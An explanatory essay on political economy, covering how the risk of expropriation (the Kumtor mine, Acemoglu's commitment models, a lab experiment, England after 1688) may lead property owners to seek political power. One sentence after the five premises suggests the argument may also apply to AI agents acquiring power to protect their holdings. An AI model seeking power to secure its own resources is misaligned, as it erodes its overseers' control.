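# Political power as protection against the seizure of property

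## Seizure, promises and political power: the terms and the argument

People who own a great deal often seek public office, a veto over legislation, or control of the institutions that make and enforce rules. Political economists explain part of this behaviour by a problem of trust. A government strong enough to defend property is also strong enough to take it, and no outside body can force such a government to keep its promises, as Acemoglu argues in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2002). Owners may therefore want political power of their own as protection. Scholars have used this idea to explain both the rise of Parliament in seventeenth-century England and why private entrepreneurs run for legislative seats in China.

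### A gold mine in Kyrgyzstan

Kumtor is an open-pit gold mine in Kyrgyzstan's Tien Shan mountains. In 2020 the Canadian company Centerra Gold ran it through local subsidiaries, and by the company's own figure the mine contributed 12.5% of the country's gross domestic product. On 10 October 2020 Sadyr Japarov, then parliament's candidate for head of government, told deputies that the mine would not become state property. He said there was no point, because the gold had run out. But he also said he would look into a new site that an earlier government had let the company develop, and "then decide what to do next" (Masalieva, *Sadyr Japarov renounces intention to nationalize Kumtor*, 2020). Japarov said he had turned down calls for nationalisation two years before, but Mining Weekly's *Kyrgyzstan in full control of Kumtor gold mine* (2021) describes him as a long-time supporter of it.

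He won the presidency a few months later. On 6 May 2021 parliament passed, in a single day, a law that let the government install an "external manager" at the mine if it judged the operation a danger to people or the environment. The next day a court fined Centerra's subsidiary US$3 billion. By the start of June the authorities said they were in full control. Centerra Gold (2021) booked a loss of US$926.4 million and valued its interest in the mine at zero.

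Expropriation, or seizure, is the taking of property by those with political power without full compensation. The Kyrgyz government denied that its takeover of the Kumtor mine was expropriation. Akylbek Japarov, the prime minister, pointed out that the state was Centerra's largest shareholder, with 33% at one time and 26% later, and said in 24.kg's *Akylbek Japarov* that it would be foolish to seize something from oneself. In the settlement of April 2022, Centerra got back the shares that the state held in it, and the state took the whole of the mine, according to RFE/RL's *Kyrgyzstan Takes Over Kumtor Gold Mine After Out-Of-Court Settlement With Centerra*. Whether the final outcome was expropriation therefore depends on what those shares were worth compared with the mine. The term fits the summer of 2021 well enough, when the state held the mine and had paid nothing for it.

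Seizure takes three forms. A state can take property outright, for example by putting its own manager in charge. It can levy a confiscatory tax, which leaves the owner with the title but little of the income. In the 1970s, Ghana's government took up to 70% of the value of the cocoa crop through a state marketing board that set the price farmers received. Officials can also extract informal payments or favours without legal basis. Centerra's complaints, which Owen reprints in *Centerra Gold initiates arbitration proceeding against the Kyrgyz Republic*, include tax claims on matters the two sides had already settled, police visits to managers' homes and a raid on the Bishkek office. Centerra did not list a demand for bribes, but officials elsewhere use such visits to obtain them. These forms overlap in practice, and lawyers speak of "creeping" expropriation. *Protecting against wrongful state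 actions*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, gives as examples a state's arbitrary refusal to renew a licence and a statute that raises the state's share of a mine's output.

The risk of seizure, written h, is the probability per period that an owner loses the property to expropriation. If h is the same every year, the chance of still holding the property after n years is (1 − h)^n. At a risk of 5% a year, an owner has only about a 36% chance of keeping the property for twenty years. How much this matters to the owner depends on patience, measured by the discount factor β, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to next year relative to this one. Property that yields 1 a year, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − β) to an owner who cannot lose it and 1/(1 − β(1 − h)) to an owner who can. With β at 0.95, a 5% risk cuts the value from 20 to about 10.3. Nobody observes h directly, so owners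 have to act on a guess. The loss of Kumtor in 2021, for example, shows that the risk in 2017 was above zero, but not that it was high.

### Promises and power

Japarov's promise to parliament was weak because it included a way out. Centerra also had a stronger promise in writing. The government had signed investment agreements in 2009 that fixed the mine's tax regime, and in September 2017, after further disputes, it signed a settlement that kept them in force. In return, Centerra's subsidiary agreed to make a one-time payment of US$57 million, most of it for a government-run nature fund, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyzstan and Centerra reach settlement concerning Kumtor gold project* (2017).

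A promise is credible if its maker will still have reason to keep it when the time comes, which depends little on sincerity. Japarov may have meant every word in October 2020, but he said he would leave the mine alone because it held too little gold to be worth taking. Early in 2021 Centerra announced a plan that would keep the mine open until 2031 and add more than 3 million ounces of gold. The plan removed the reason Japarov had given, whether or not it influenced anyone in Bishkek.

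North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe two ways a ruler can make a promise that people believe. The ruler can build up a record of keeping to the rules, so that breaking them would damage a valuable reputation, or can be bound by constraints that prevent breaking them. They think the record alone has very seldom been enough, because rulers short of money eventually break the rules and sacrifice their reputation. The second way requires a commitment device, which is an arrangement that makes a promise credible by changing what its maker can do or gain later.

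Mining contracts contain many attempts at such devices. *Constitutional Versus Contractual Commitments by Governments* describes the "stabilization" clause, in which a government promises not to change the taxes on a project, and raises the question of whether a government can bind itself in this way. The Kumtor agreements sent disputes to a single arbitrator in Stockholm, under the law of the State of New York, which put the ruling out of reach of Kyrgyz courts. These provisions did not keep Centerra in possession of the mine, but they may have helped the company recover its shares.

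Political power is the ability to decide, block or enforce collective rules. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, divide it by source. De jure power comes from political institutions, through an office, a vote in parliament or a veto. De facto power comes from arms, money or the ability to organise people, whatever the constitution prescribes. In their example, Salvador Allende had the legal powers of Chile's president in 1973, but the army had the guns and removed him. General Pinochet, who led the coup, rewrote the constitution in 1980 because, on their account, de facto power tends to be temporary and he wanted to fix the army's position in law before conditions changed.

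Rulers cannot credibly promise not to use their power, and citizens cannot credibly promise to compensate rulers who give it up, since former rulers have no means of collecting. Acemoglu calls this the double commitment problem. Power sharing means that several people or groups hold enough power to resist a breach of the rules.

### Binding the ruler, arming the owner

An arbitration clause protects property by limiting what the government can do to it, or by giving the government more to lose if it seizes it, even when the owner has no other power. A castle protects property by giving the owner the means to defend it. According to The American Interest's *Oligarchy and Democracy* (2011), the rich relied on castles, militias or direct rule for most of history, until the modern state and its impersonal laws took over much of the protection of their property. Centerra, a foreign company that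 could not stand for the Kyrgyz parliament, mainly had protections that bind the government.

Political power held by an owner mostly gives the owner a weapon, though a legal veto also binds the government. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the English Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of its agreements. This rule bound the king, and because Parliament also "represented wealth holders", in the words of North and Weingast, it gave owners a weapon too. The distinction matters because owners can use a weapon for more than defence. A seat in the cabinet might help a mine's owner take the mine next door, whereas a clause that stops the government from taking the owner's mine would not. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly warn that a small propertied group in power may secure its own property and leave everyone else's exposed.

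For that reason it is hard to tell from the outside why an owner wants power. The protective motive is the wish to keep what one already has, and the profit motive is the wish to gain more through contracts, subsidies or the property of others. Domestic owners in Kyrgyzstan could have either. The Wilson Center's *All in the Family?* (2011) summarises a talk in which the researcher Regine Spector explained that the country had more than 400 bazaars in 2005, with yearly sales in the billions of dollars, and that many of the people who own them and collect the rents sit in parliament. A bazaar owner might want a seat to keep the president's relatives away from the stalls or to get hold of the next plot of land, and the same seat would serve both purposes.

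One way to learn whether people seek office to protect their property or to profit is to ask them. *Motivations to Run* (2019), a chapter in a book on Chinese entrepreneurs who become legislators, reports from interviews that securing property is a main reason they seek office. This evidence is useful, but people who have gained from office have some reason to describe themselves as defending what was theirs. Assuming the motive is worse than asking about it. The political scientist Jeffrey Winters treats the defence of wealth as the driving force of rule by the rich from early chiefdoms onwards, and *Billionaires Oligarchy within*, a review of his book *Oligarchy* in La Vie des idées, objects that he assumes this motive without proving it. The reviewer also notes that some rulers gather wealth in order to stay in power, which reverses the explanation. A cleaner test is to see what happens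 when h, the risk of seizure, changes, because the protective motive disappears when there is no risk, while the profit motive stays just as strong.

### The five premises

The argument from the risk of seizure to the search for power runs as follows.

1. The owner cares about keeping the property over time.
2. Those able to seize it cannot credibly promise not to.
3. A share in political power lowers the risk of seizure.
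4. No other protection lowers the risk more cheaply, and the bid for power does not itself raise it.
5. So the risk of seizure gives the owner a reason to seek power that more wealth would not satisfy.

The fifth is the conclusion, but it adds a claim about wealth that is not in the other four, and it can fail even if they hold. The list does not require the owner to be human, so it may also cover AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals over many steps and can act on the world, for example by spending money.

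An owner who plans to sell next year, or who cares little about the future, has little to protect. If owners respond to the threat of seizure by running down their assets and spending the proceeds, that would be evidence that they are not motivated by keeping the property over time.

If rulers kept their promises for decades, even though they would have gained by seizing property and nobody could have stopped them, that would count against the claim that their promises are not credible. Reputation might explain such a record, and Acemoglu allows that repeated dealings between a state and its citizens may support some commitment of this kind. The important test is whether that commitment holds during a war or fiscal crisis, when a ruler may care much less about being able to borrow next year.

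If political power lowers the risk of seizure, owners in office should lose their property less often than similar owners outside it. Likewise, property in a country should become safer after owners gain a veto. Historians disagree about whether this happened in England. Cox (2012) sides with North and Weingast but cites other scholars who find no sharp change in the protection of property at the Revolution. The Kyrgyz bazaars don't clearly support the claim either. Their owners often sit in parliament, and the presidential family never took direct control of the bazaars, but Spector's account credits informal ties between business and the state, and owners with good ties may be the ones who win seats.

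The argument would also be weaker if owners could protect their property cheaply without political power. Kumtor's investors once had insurance against expropriation, and MIGA, the World Bank's insurance arm, reinsured part of it, according to MIGA's *Kumtor Gold Company*. Owners can move money abroad, unlike a mine, and in FORO's *Beyond Elites* (2025) Winters cites estimates that offshore havens hold $30 to $40 trillion. He also says that some of the very rich let others spend the time and money on defending wealth, and that most of them regard visible power as risky.

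A bid for power can also provoke the ruler. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first leader after independence, limited the size of the businesses that Ghanaians could own and let in foreign investors instead. One of his economic advisers later said that Nkrumah feared African business would grow into a rival power. Acemoglu and colleagues take this case from the economist Tony Killick. If rulers commonly react like this, an owner who seeks office may be less safe than one who stays out of politics.

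The remaining claim is that more wealth would not be a substitute for political power. It fails if wealth by itself lowers the risk of seizure, and there is some reason to think it can, because money is one source of de facto power. An owner rich enough to hire guards and lawyers, or to make the government depend on his taxes, might get all the protection he needs by growing richer. The state took Kumtor even though it was the country's largest private taxpayer, but one mine is not enough evidence to settle the question. The claim also implies that the rich should lose interest in office, or at least in office as protection, where courts already make property safe. Winters's theory similarly implies that once the law secures property, the rich no longer need to rule and turn to defending their income against taxes. Michael Bloomberg nonetheless became mayor of New York, where the risk of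 losing his company to the state must have been close to zero, so he probably wanted the office for some reason other than protection from seizure.

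## Why a ruler's promise not to seize property may not be believed

The second premise is that those able to seize property cannot credibly promise not to, even though rulers would often profit from making such a promise. Owners who fear seizure invest less, which leaves the ruler less to tax. Both sides would gain if the ruler promised moderate taxes and the owners believed the promise.

The Coase theorem, which goes back to a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase, holds that people with clearly defined rights and no obstacles to bargaining will agree on whatever arrangement produces the most. Who holds the rights at the start affects only how the parties divide the gain. In the paper he circulated in 2002 and published in 2003, Acemoglu asks why politics does not work the same way. If it did, a dictatorship and a democracy in similar conditions would choose equally productive policies,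 and the dictator would keep more of the proceeds.

Korea is one of Acemoglu's reasons for thinking that rulers and citizens don't always make deals that would benefit both. In the figures he uses, North and South Korea both had an income of about $770 per head in 1950, in 1990 international dollars. By the late 1990s, the South had reached $12,152 and the North only $1,183. The gap was so large that better policies in the North could have paid for a very generous pension for its rulers and still left everyone else richer. Acemoglu thinks the leaders could see by the 1990s, if not earlier, that their policies were failing, but kept them because they did better under the existing system than they would have without it. This doesn't explain why no one agreed to exchange better policies for such a pension.

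### Nobody enforces a contract against the state

Coase's bargains need contracts because one side usually delivers before the other. Two companies can rely on a contract because a court will order the loser of a dispute to pay, and the police will enforce the order. When a government signs a contract with a company, the government controls the police, so the company cannot count on them to enforce it. A foreign arbitrator, like the one in the Kumtor agreements, can order compensation but cannot send officers to reopen a mine.

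This creates a double commitment problem. Once the citizens have invested, a ruler who promised restraint has both the means and the motive to take more than the agreed amount. If he instead gives up his power in exchange for a yearly payment, he cannot force the citizens to keep paying.

So a ruler may refuse to give up power even when others would pay him more for it than it is worth to him. He is in much the same position as an owner who fears seizure, because once he has exchanged his power for a pension, others can take the pension. Real rulers often also have to worry that their successors will put them on trial, which makes giving up power even harder.

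Holcombe uses the Coase theorem to explain who can take part in political bargaining. On his account, members of the elite can bargain with one another over policy because their transaction costs are low, while high transaction costs shut the masses out. This gives owners a reason to join the elite even in a country where nobody seizes property, and that reason has little to do with broken promises.

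### Citizens invest first, and the ruler taxes afterwards

Acemoglu's model has one ruler and a large number of identical citizens. Each year runs in the same order:

1. The ruler decides whether to give up power. If he does, nobody can tax the citizens against their will again.
2. The citizens choose how much effort to invest, written e, and whether to produce in the open or off the books.
3. If the ruler has kept his power, he looks at what they have produced in the open and takes as much of it as he likes.
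4. Everyone consumes what they have left.

With effort e, open production yields e^(1 − α), where α is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the technology. Production off the books, which the ruler cannot tax, yields b^α × e^(1 − α), where b lies between 0 and 1 and measures how good this alternative is. Effort costs the citizens (1 − α)e. Natural resources provide income R, which the ruler can take whatever the citizens do.

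If nobody taxed them, citizens would choose e = 1 in the open, which produces 1 and leaves them α after the cost of their effort. Off the books, their best choice is e = b, which leaves them αb. Working in the open therefore adds α(1 − b) a year, which the ruler and the citizens could share. If α is 0.4 and b is 0.5, citizens get 0.4 in the open and 0.2 off the books, so there is 0.2 a year to share.

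Suppose first that the game lasts one year, or that nobody remembers what happened in earlier years. Once the output exists, the ruler gains nothing by leaving any of it, so he takes it all. The citizens foresee this and produce off the books, and the ruler ends up with only R. He would do better with a modest tax on open production, and he would promise one in the spring, but he sets the tax in the autumn, after the citizens have spent their effort. If a contract could hold him to a tax of 0.2 on top of R, the citizens would produce as much as possible and he would collect the whole gain. In this version of the model, the ruler therefore loses more than anyone else from being unable to bind himself.

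In this outcome, the ruler seizes only the natural resource income, because the citizens have left nothing else to take. The number of seizures is therefore a poor guide to how safe property is. Where seizures are rare, owners may trust the government, or they may have stopped building anything worth taking.

### When repetition makes the promise credible

If the game repeats every year, the citizens can punish the ruler. They agree to produce in the open and pay a certain tax as long as he has never taken more. If he ever does, they move their production off the books permanently. Breaking the agreement therefore gets him one year's output and then only R every year after, instead of the agreed tax every year.

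How he weighs the two depends on his patience, β, and on q, the chance each year that he loses office to a rival. A ruler who may be gone next year cares less about next year's taxes, so he gives them a weight of only β(1 − q). To be worth as much to him as a single year's output of 1, the yearly tax on top of R has to be at least 1 − β(1 − q). The citizens will pay at most α(1 − b), since above that they would rather work off the books. Full investment therefore survives if

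1 − β(1 − q) ≤ α(1 − b).

When this condition fails, the citizens can still keep the ruler honest by producing less, because a smaller output tempts him less. At effort e, the most they will pay on top of R is e^(1 − α) − (1 − α)e − αb, and the least that keeps him honest is (1 − β(1 − q)) × e^(1 − α). The first amount has to be at least as large as the second, which after rearranging gives

β(1 − q) × e^(1 − α) − (1 − α)e ≥ αb.

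The left side is largest when e = (β(1 − q))^(1/α), and there it equals α × (β(1 − q))^(1/α). So some open production is possible if (β(1 − q))^(1/α) is at least b. (The working paper gives this formula for a ruler who might lose office, but its version for a ruler who cannot has an extra α that looks like a misprint.)

With α = 0.4, b = 0.5 and β = 0.9, the result is different for each of three rulers who differ only in how secure they are.

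| Chance of losing office each year (q) | Tax the ruler needs at full investment | Most the citizens will pay | (β(1 − q))^(1/α), which must reach 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.20 | 0.68 | Full investment |
| 0.15 | 0.235 | 0.20 | 0.51 | Reduced investment |
| 0.20 | 0.280 | 0.20 | 0.44 | No open production |

The promise holds completely until q reaches about 0.11 and fails completely above about 0.16. In this example, a ruler who expects nine or more years in office is fully believable, and one who expects six is not believable at all. These numbers only illustrate the model, since nobody has estimated α or b for a real country. But the narrow range suggests that a fairly small change in a ruler's prospects could greatly reduce owners' trust.

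Another counterintuitive result is that the ruler's promise becomes weaker when citizens have a better way to produce off the books (a higher b). He can then collect less tax on open production, so he has less to lose by breaking his promise. With b at 0.7 instead of 0.5, even the ruler with q at 0.05 gets no open production.

Citizens who act separately can also undermine a ruler's promise not to seize property. When property is safe only if everyone invests less, each citizen still wants to invest fully, because one person's output is too small to tempt the ruler. If they all do so, total output becomes large enough to be worth seizing and the agreement collapses. The ruler can prevent this with a tax that rises with income, which discourages people from investing too much. A tax that looks wasteful may therefore keep property safe, though Acemoglu says it is unclear how much this matters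 in practice.

### Losing office by chance and losing it as punishment

In the model, the ruler's chance of losing office, q, does not depend on whether he seizes property, so a higher q only shortens the time over which he benefits from keeping his promise. Acemoglu then also lets the citizens try to remove the ruler after he has set his tax. The attempt has a small cost to them and succeeds with probability p. A ruler they remove does not keep what he took that year.

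A higher p makes the promise stronger, because it threatens only the ruler who breaks it. Acemoglu works this out with q at zero, but it is easy to put the two together. Leaving out R, the ruler now keeps what he seizes only with probability 1 − p, so the condition for full investment becomes

(1 − p)(1 − β(1 − q)) ≤ α(1 − b).

The least secure of the three rulers, with q at 0.20, made a worthless promise. If the citizens have a 30% chance of removing him after a seizure, the left side falls from 0.28 to 0.196. That is just below 0.2, so they can now invest fully. They never have to use this power as long as he doesn't seize their property. This is the first sign in the model that owners' political power can protect their property.

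The citizens' threat to remove the ruler must also be believable. Removing him does not bring back what he took, so they do it only because they expect his successor to respect the agreement and because they lose little by trying. If they thought the next ruler would be just as bad, they would have no reason to act, and the current one would have nothing to fear. In the model, all citizens hold this power together. Whether a single owner would be safer with a seat in parliament needs a separate argument.

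Giving citizens more bargaining power does not make the ruler's promise more believable. In Acemoglu's model, it gives them a larger share of the gain from working in the open but does not change the ruler's temptation to break the promise. An owner who negotiates a lower tax rate, for example, gains money but has no more reason to trust the ruler. When the promise holds only partly, more bargaining power for citizens even lowers investment, because they do the extra work while much of the benefit goes to keeping the ruler content. In the example with q at 0.15, effort would be about 0.66 if the ruler dictated terms and about 0.51 if the citizens did.

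The finding that turnover weakens the promise depends on what happens to a ruler after he leaves office. In the 2002 model he gets nothing. Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011), in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, study several groups that take turns in power and keep working when they are out of it. Whoever is in power can reward or punish the groups that ruled before. Under a fully efficient agreement, each group gets the same income whether or not it rules, so a longer spell in power only raises the value of breaking the agreement, because the group can keep seizing everything for longer. Contrary to the earlier result, frequent changes of power therefore make efficient agreements easier to sustain.

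This partly contradicts a well-known view, associated with the economists Mancur Olson and Martin McGuire, that a settled dictator treats property better than a "roving bandit" who will soon move on. In the 2009 version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues note that distortions still shrink while the same group stays in power for a long time. They also look only at the best agreements the groups could reach, and real groups may do worse. Still, the later model suggests that an owner's security depends on what happens to the ruler after he loses power, as well as on how long he rules. A ruler who expects to live under his successors as a property owner has much more reason to leave behind rules that protect property than one who expects exile.

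### A laboratory test

Historical cases in which only the credibility of a promise changes are rare. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, therefore had students play a simplified version of Acemoglu's model. They ran ten sessions of 16 participants at the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina between August and November 2012. The instructions avoided political language and used only the labels "player 1" and "player 2". The students earned US$22.50 on average, most of it from their results in the game.

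The citizen chose an effort level, e, from five options between 0 and 1, and earned 0.5 + 2e. He also got (1 − e²)/2 from leisure, which the ruler could not tax. Before he worked, he promised the ruler a payment if the ruler gave up the power to tax. A ruler who refused promised a tax instead. The pair could earn at most 2.5 points in total, when the citizen chose full effort.

The four treatments differed only in how far the promises were binding. A ruler whose promise turned out not to be binding could set a new tax after the citizen had worked. Each treatment ran for four paid rounds with 20 pairs in each, and the computer reshuffled partners after every round.

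| Whose promise binds | Predicted total | Actual total | Average effort | Rulers who gave up power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1.00 | 1.51 | 0.33 | 10% |
| The ruler's, with 25% probability | 1.88 | 1.53 | 0.34 | 3.8% |
| The ruler's, with 75% probability | 2.50 | 1.96 | 0.63 | 2.5% |
| The citizen's, always | 2.50 | 2.01 | 0.66 | 51% |

Stronger commitment raised pairs' earnings, as the theory predicts. Pairs earned about 0.44 points more when the ruler's promise had a 75% chance of being binding than when no promise was binding, and about 0.50 points more when the citizen's promise was always binding. Both differences are statistically significant. The citizen's promise helped mainly by getting rulers to step down. When rulers did so, citizens put in almost full effort and the pair earned a total of 2.49 points, nearly the maximum.

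Commitment mattered less than the theory predicted. Raising the chance that a ruler's promise would bind from zero to 25% made no measurable difference, when it should have brought a large improvement. With no commitment at all, pairs earned 50% more than predicted, mainly because citizens worked anyway, not because rulers kept their promises. Rulers who kept power in that treatment promised an average tax of 0.89 points but later demanded an average of 1.77, which was more than the average citizen had earned, and they took about 96% of the citizens' income. Most citizens got nothing for their work. On average, citizens ended up with 0.43 points, when they could have had 0.50 by not working.

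Galiani and colleagues suggest that altruism explains some of this. In 8 cases out of 80, rulers gave up power with no guarantee of getting anything in return, and the citizens voluntarily paid them 0.59 points on average. These rulers still got less than those who kept power, who made 0.98 points on average, but with so few cases the difference is not statistically significant.

The treatment in which the citizen's promise was always binding comes closest to testing the second half of the double commitment problem. When payment was guaranteed, the share of rulers who stepped down rose from one in ten to about half, although the theory predicted that all of them would. Rulers who accepted had been offered an average of 1.19 points, compared with 0.74 for those who refused. Rulers who stayed in power in this treatment earned 1.02 points on average, so refusing the lower offers was reasonable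 and can be explained without assuming that rulers valued power for its own sake.

Galiani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bracht and Feltovich, which also found that small commitments do little to encourage investment. One player could put money into escrow and would lose it if he kept everything the other player's investment had earned. Only a large deposit got the other player to invest. If governments resemble these players at all, a weak clause in a contract may be worth little more to an owner than no clause.

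The experiment shows that people who can take what others have produced, after promising restraint, usually take nearly all of it when nothing stops them. But the players were students playing for a few dollars, which is very different from being a finance minister facing a deficit, and the experiment did not involve property that takes years to build. It also provides little evidence about reputation, because the players could not identify their partners or see how they had behaved with others.

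### Can reputation do the job alone?

A ruler's promise may still be believable, because governments deal with the same owners for decades and a good reputation should be worth more to them than any single seizure. In Acemoglu's model, this holds when the ruler is patient and secure. The threat that citizens will stop investing is then enough to protect property, even without a constitution or parliament. South Korea seems to fit this pattern. Acemoglu calls Syngman Rhee and General Park "highly dictatorial", yet says they refrained from the worst kinds of predation, and he finds no major violations of property rights in the country. Owners there prospered without much power to stop the government. Acemoglu does not explain why these rulers held back, so reputation is only one possible reason.

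Even where the conditions hold, repetition makes trust possible but does not guarantee it. It is also an equilibrium for citizens to expect the worst and hide everything, because a ruler who expects them to hide has no reason to refrain from seizing property. Citizens must also coordinate to punish a ruler who does seize it. If they return to open production after a year or two, or if each waits for the others to act, the ruler loses very little.

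The model also deals with property like a harvest, which citizens have to produce again each year and can withhold. A government that seizes a gold mine, by contrast, gets the ore year after year for as long as it can run the mine, and the old owner has nothing left to withhold. Only other investors can punish the government, and they will do so only if they think the same could happen to them. This may be part of why the Kyrgyz government insisted that Kumtor was a special case and not an expropriation. A government that can persuade other investors of this keeps both the mine and most of its reputation.

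Concern for his reputation also restrains a ruler least when he is in trouble. In Acemoglu's model, q is the same every year, so a ruler never breaks an agreement that citizens were willing to enter. Suppose instead that q is 0.05 when the citizens invest and jumps to 0.20 before the ruler sets the tax, because of a lost war or the threat of a coup. The citizens invested because they reasonably believed he would keep his word, but he now gains more by taking everything. A ruler who suddenly needs money this year more than he needs next year's taxes is in much the same position, because his β has fallen. The risk of seizure, h, is then roughly the chance of such a crisis in a given year, which can be well above zero even if the ruler has an excellent record and means what he says.

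Reputation and power differ most clearly in this case. A good record helps an owner only while the ruler still cares about the future. The power to remove the ruler protects the owner even when he no longer does, because it puts at risk what he takes today. In the example, a 30% chance of removal would stop the seizure even after q had jumped to 0.20, as long as the agreed tax was already close to the most that citizens would pay.

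## How a share in political power can secure property

Citizens in Acemoglu's model share the power to remove a ruler, whereas an owner who seeks a seat in parliament or a veto wants power of his own. Giving owners such power makes property safer only if the existing rulers have a reason to let them in and not to remove them once there is something worth seizing.

### Why a larger ruling group keeps its word

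Guimaraes and Sheedy (2015), in *Guarding the Guardians*, try to explain both. In their model everyone starts out alike, and nobody stands above the rulers to enforce anything. Events run in this order:

1. The ruling group decides who belongs to it and how much everyone will get to consume, including people who invest.
2. Anyone can rebel. Rebels who win take over the positions of power and write new rules.
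3. Some people outside the group get a chance to invest. They cannot recover the effort they put in.
4. Anyone can rebel again, including the rulers themselves.
5. If nobody does, everyone receives what the rules promised.

Those in power have an advantage in a fight because each of them can put up resistance of strength d without effort, like a defender inside a castle, while rebels have to exert themselves. People join a rebellion only if they expect a place in the next ruling group, and they fight only as hard as that place is worth to them.

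Without investment, the rulers face a simple trade-off. A larger group can hold down the rest of the population more easily and so tax it more, but it has to split the takings among more people. If each worker produces y, the group's members do best when it makes up a share d/(y + 2d) of the population. Each member then consumes d more than a worker. The rulers can't let in extra members on worse terms, because someone with the same fighting strength but a smaller income would be the first to join a rebellion.

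Once people have invested, the rulers are tempted to write new rules that redistribute the capital. If the ruling group is already the size its members prefer, they can do this without any of them losing their place, and nobody with power resists.

Now suppose the group is larger than that. Anyone plotting to write new rules will want a smaller group, and the members who would lose their places will resist. If the group makes up a share m of the population and would shrink to m′, each plotter who stays in power has to overcome resistance of d × (m − m′)/m′. The old rules survive if this resistance is at least as large as the plotter's gain from the new rules.

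Payments can't replace a share in political power, because the rulers have to discourage an uprising and a coup at the same time. Money to keep the workers content has to come from the rulers, which gives them more reason to plot, and payments to the rulers anger the workers. Taking the money from the investors would mean seizing the property that the payments are meant to protect.

In a hypothetical country of 100,000 people, y and d both equal 1, and 15,000 people get a chance to produce 0.9 units of capital. The effort required varies among them, spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. The model's formulas then give these results.

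| | Investments made | People in power | Income of each ruler | Average for everyone, after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors have no protection | 0 | 33,333 | 1.333 | 0.667 |
| What the rulers choose | 1,875 | 33,708 | 1.339 | 0.677 |
| Best for the population, given the same threats of rebellion | 4,375 | 34,792 | 1.329 | 0.682 |

Giving 375 more people a share in power is enough to make 1,875 investments worthwhile. The protection is limited, since an investor who produces 0.9 ends up only 0.2 ahead of a worker. If the rulers shared power with about 1,100 more, another 2,500 people would invest and the population as a whole would gain, but the rulers would be worse off than if they had protected nobody.

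Rulers share too little power because they lose more from each new member of their group than the country does. The country loses only one worker's output, but the existing rulers must also give the newcomer the same privileged income they receive. Guimaraes and Sheedy think this may be why the Stuart kings resisted Parliament so stubbornly, since a king with a smaller share of a larger total can end up with less.

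The model also suggests that rulers might share power when new technology makes investment more profitable, because the gains from sharing it then outweigh the losses. Parliaments and independent courts may have arisen partly for this reason. This would be difficult to test, because safer property may itself encourage new technology.

The investors in this model hold no power. The additional rulers don't represent them or care about them, and only want to keep their own places. An owner without a seat is still protected if many people in government would lose theirs when someone rewrote the rules. But anyone who gets a seat gains d, whether or not he has property to protect, so even an owner who wanted it only for safety profits from it. That makes the protective motive hard to separate from the profit motive, even in theory.

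### Can rulers become trustworthy without giving up power?

Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, argues that a share in political power can secure property. In his model, an elite with E members can take what everyone else has produced and divide it equally, so each member gets 1/E. It can also spend the same goods on something that benefits everyone, such as roads, with each unit spent worth G to every person. The elite prefers to spend the goods this way once E is at least 1/G.

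If G is 0.02, an elite of 20 will divide the goods and an elite of 50 will build roads. People outside the elite know this, so they work only if the elite is large enough. An elite of 20 may therefore grant property rights to 30 more people so that it will later prefer building roads to dividing the goods. It will stop there, because each further person it admits leaves one fewer to take from. Langtry gives China after 1978 as an example. The Communist Party let farmers and village enterprises keep more of what they earned and built a great deal of infrastructure without giving anyone a vote.

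This is weaker protection than it sounds. Langtry assumes that the elite cannot withdraw property rights once it has granted them, but owners have reason to doubt such a promise. People outside the elite don't keep what they produce in either case, since the elite takes it to pay for the roads. The model may explain why people work hard under rulers who answer to nobody, but it gives an owner little reason to feel safe under them. In *Guarding the Guardians*, by contrast, the newcomers can fight for their places, so nobody has to assume the rulers will leave them alone.

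### England after 1688

The early Stuart kings regularly broke their promises to people with money. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest and then demanded that the lenders renew the loan, year after year. They didn't get their money back until 1628. James also sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to limit the number, but he sold so many that by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. In 1640 the government of his son, Charles I, seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety, and many of them went bankrupt.

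Wealthy people already had some political power, and the kings worked to weaken it. North and Weingast write that the sale of peerages doubled the number of lay members of the House of Lords before the Civil War, which made each existing seat less useful as protection against the Crown. In the 1680s the Crown issued new charters to many of the towns that sent members to Parliament. These towns then elected 104 members, only one of whom belonged to the Whigs, the party that opposed the king.

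After the Revolution, Parliament demanded sole authority over new taxes, the right to audit spending, and judges whom the king could not dismiss at will. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, thinks the most important change was a less famous one, that Parliament stopped granting the main taxes for life. It gave William III the customs revenue for six months, then another six months, then one year, four years and five years.

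Cox measures the effect as the share of the Crown's income that Parliament could threaten to cut off. If a tax that yields T a year runs out in n years, the Crown has a permanent income of P a year, and the discount rate is r, the threat is worth T(1 + r)^−n/(P + T) of the Crown's yearly revenue. This share was about 7% under James II and about 69% under William and Mary. Short grants help most when a ruler stops caring about the distant future, because even a king desperate for money this year will miss revenue that stops in six months.

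North and Weingast grant that Parliament's motives were "no more lofty" than the king's, but they argue that it could not easily use its new power to seize property itself. A scheme to enrich one group at public expense now needed the agreement of both the Crown and Parliament, and it had to survive the courts. In 1641 Parliament had also destroyed much of the royal machinery for enforcing seizures, and too many people would have opposed rebuilding it.

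Lenders responded by lending the government much more. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1731. North and Weingast conclude that lenders saw less risk, since heavier borrowing would normally push rates up.

The interest rates are weaker evidence than they look. *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars, and that they moved together with Dutch rates. Britain also borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. Rates in London had been falling since long before 1688. *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century* (Sussman, 2022) shows that the rates the city's government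 paid fell by 3.5 percentage points during the century, much as rates did elsewhere in Europe.

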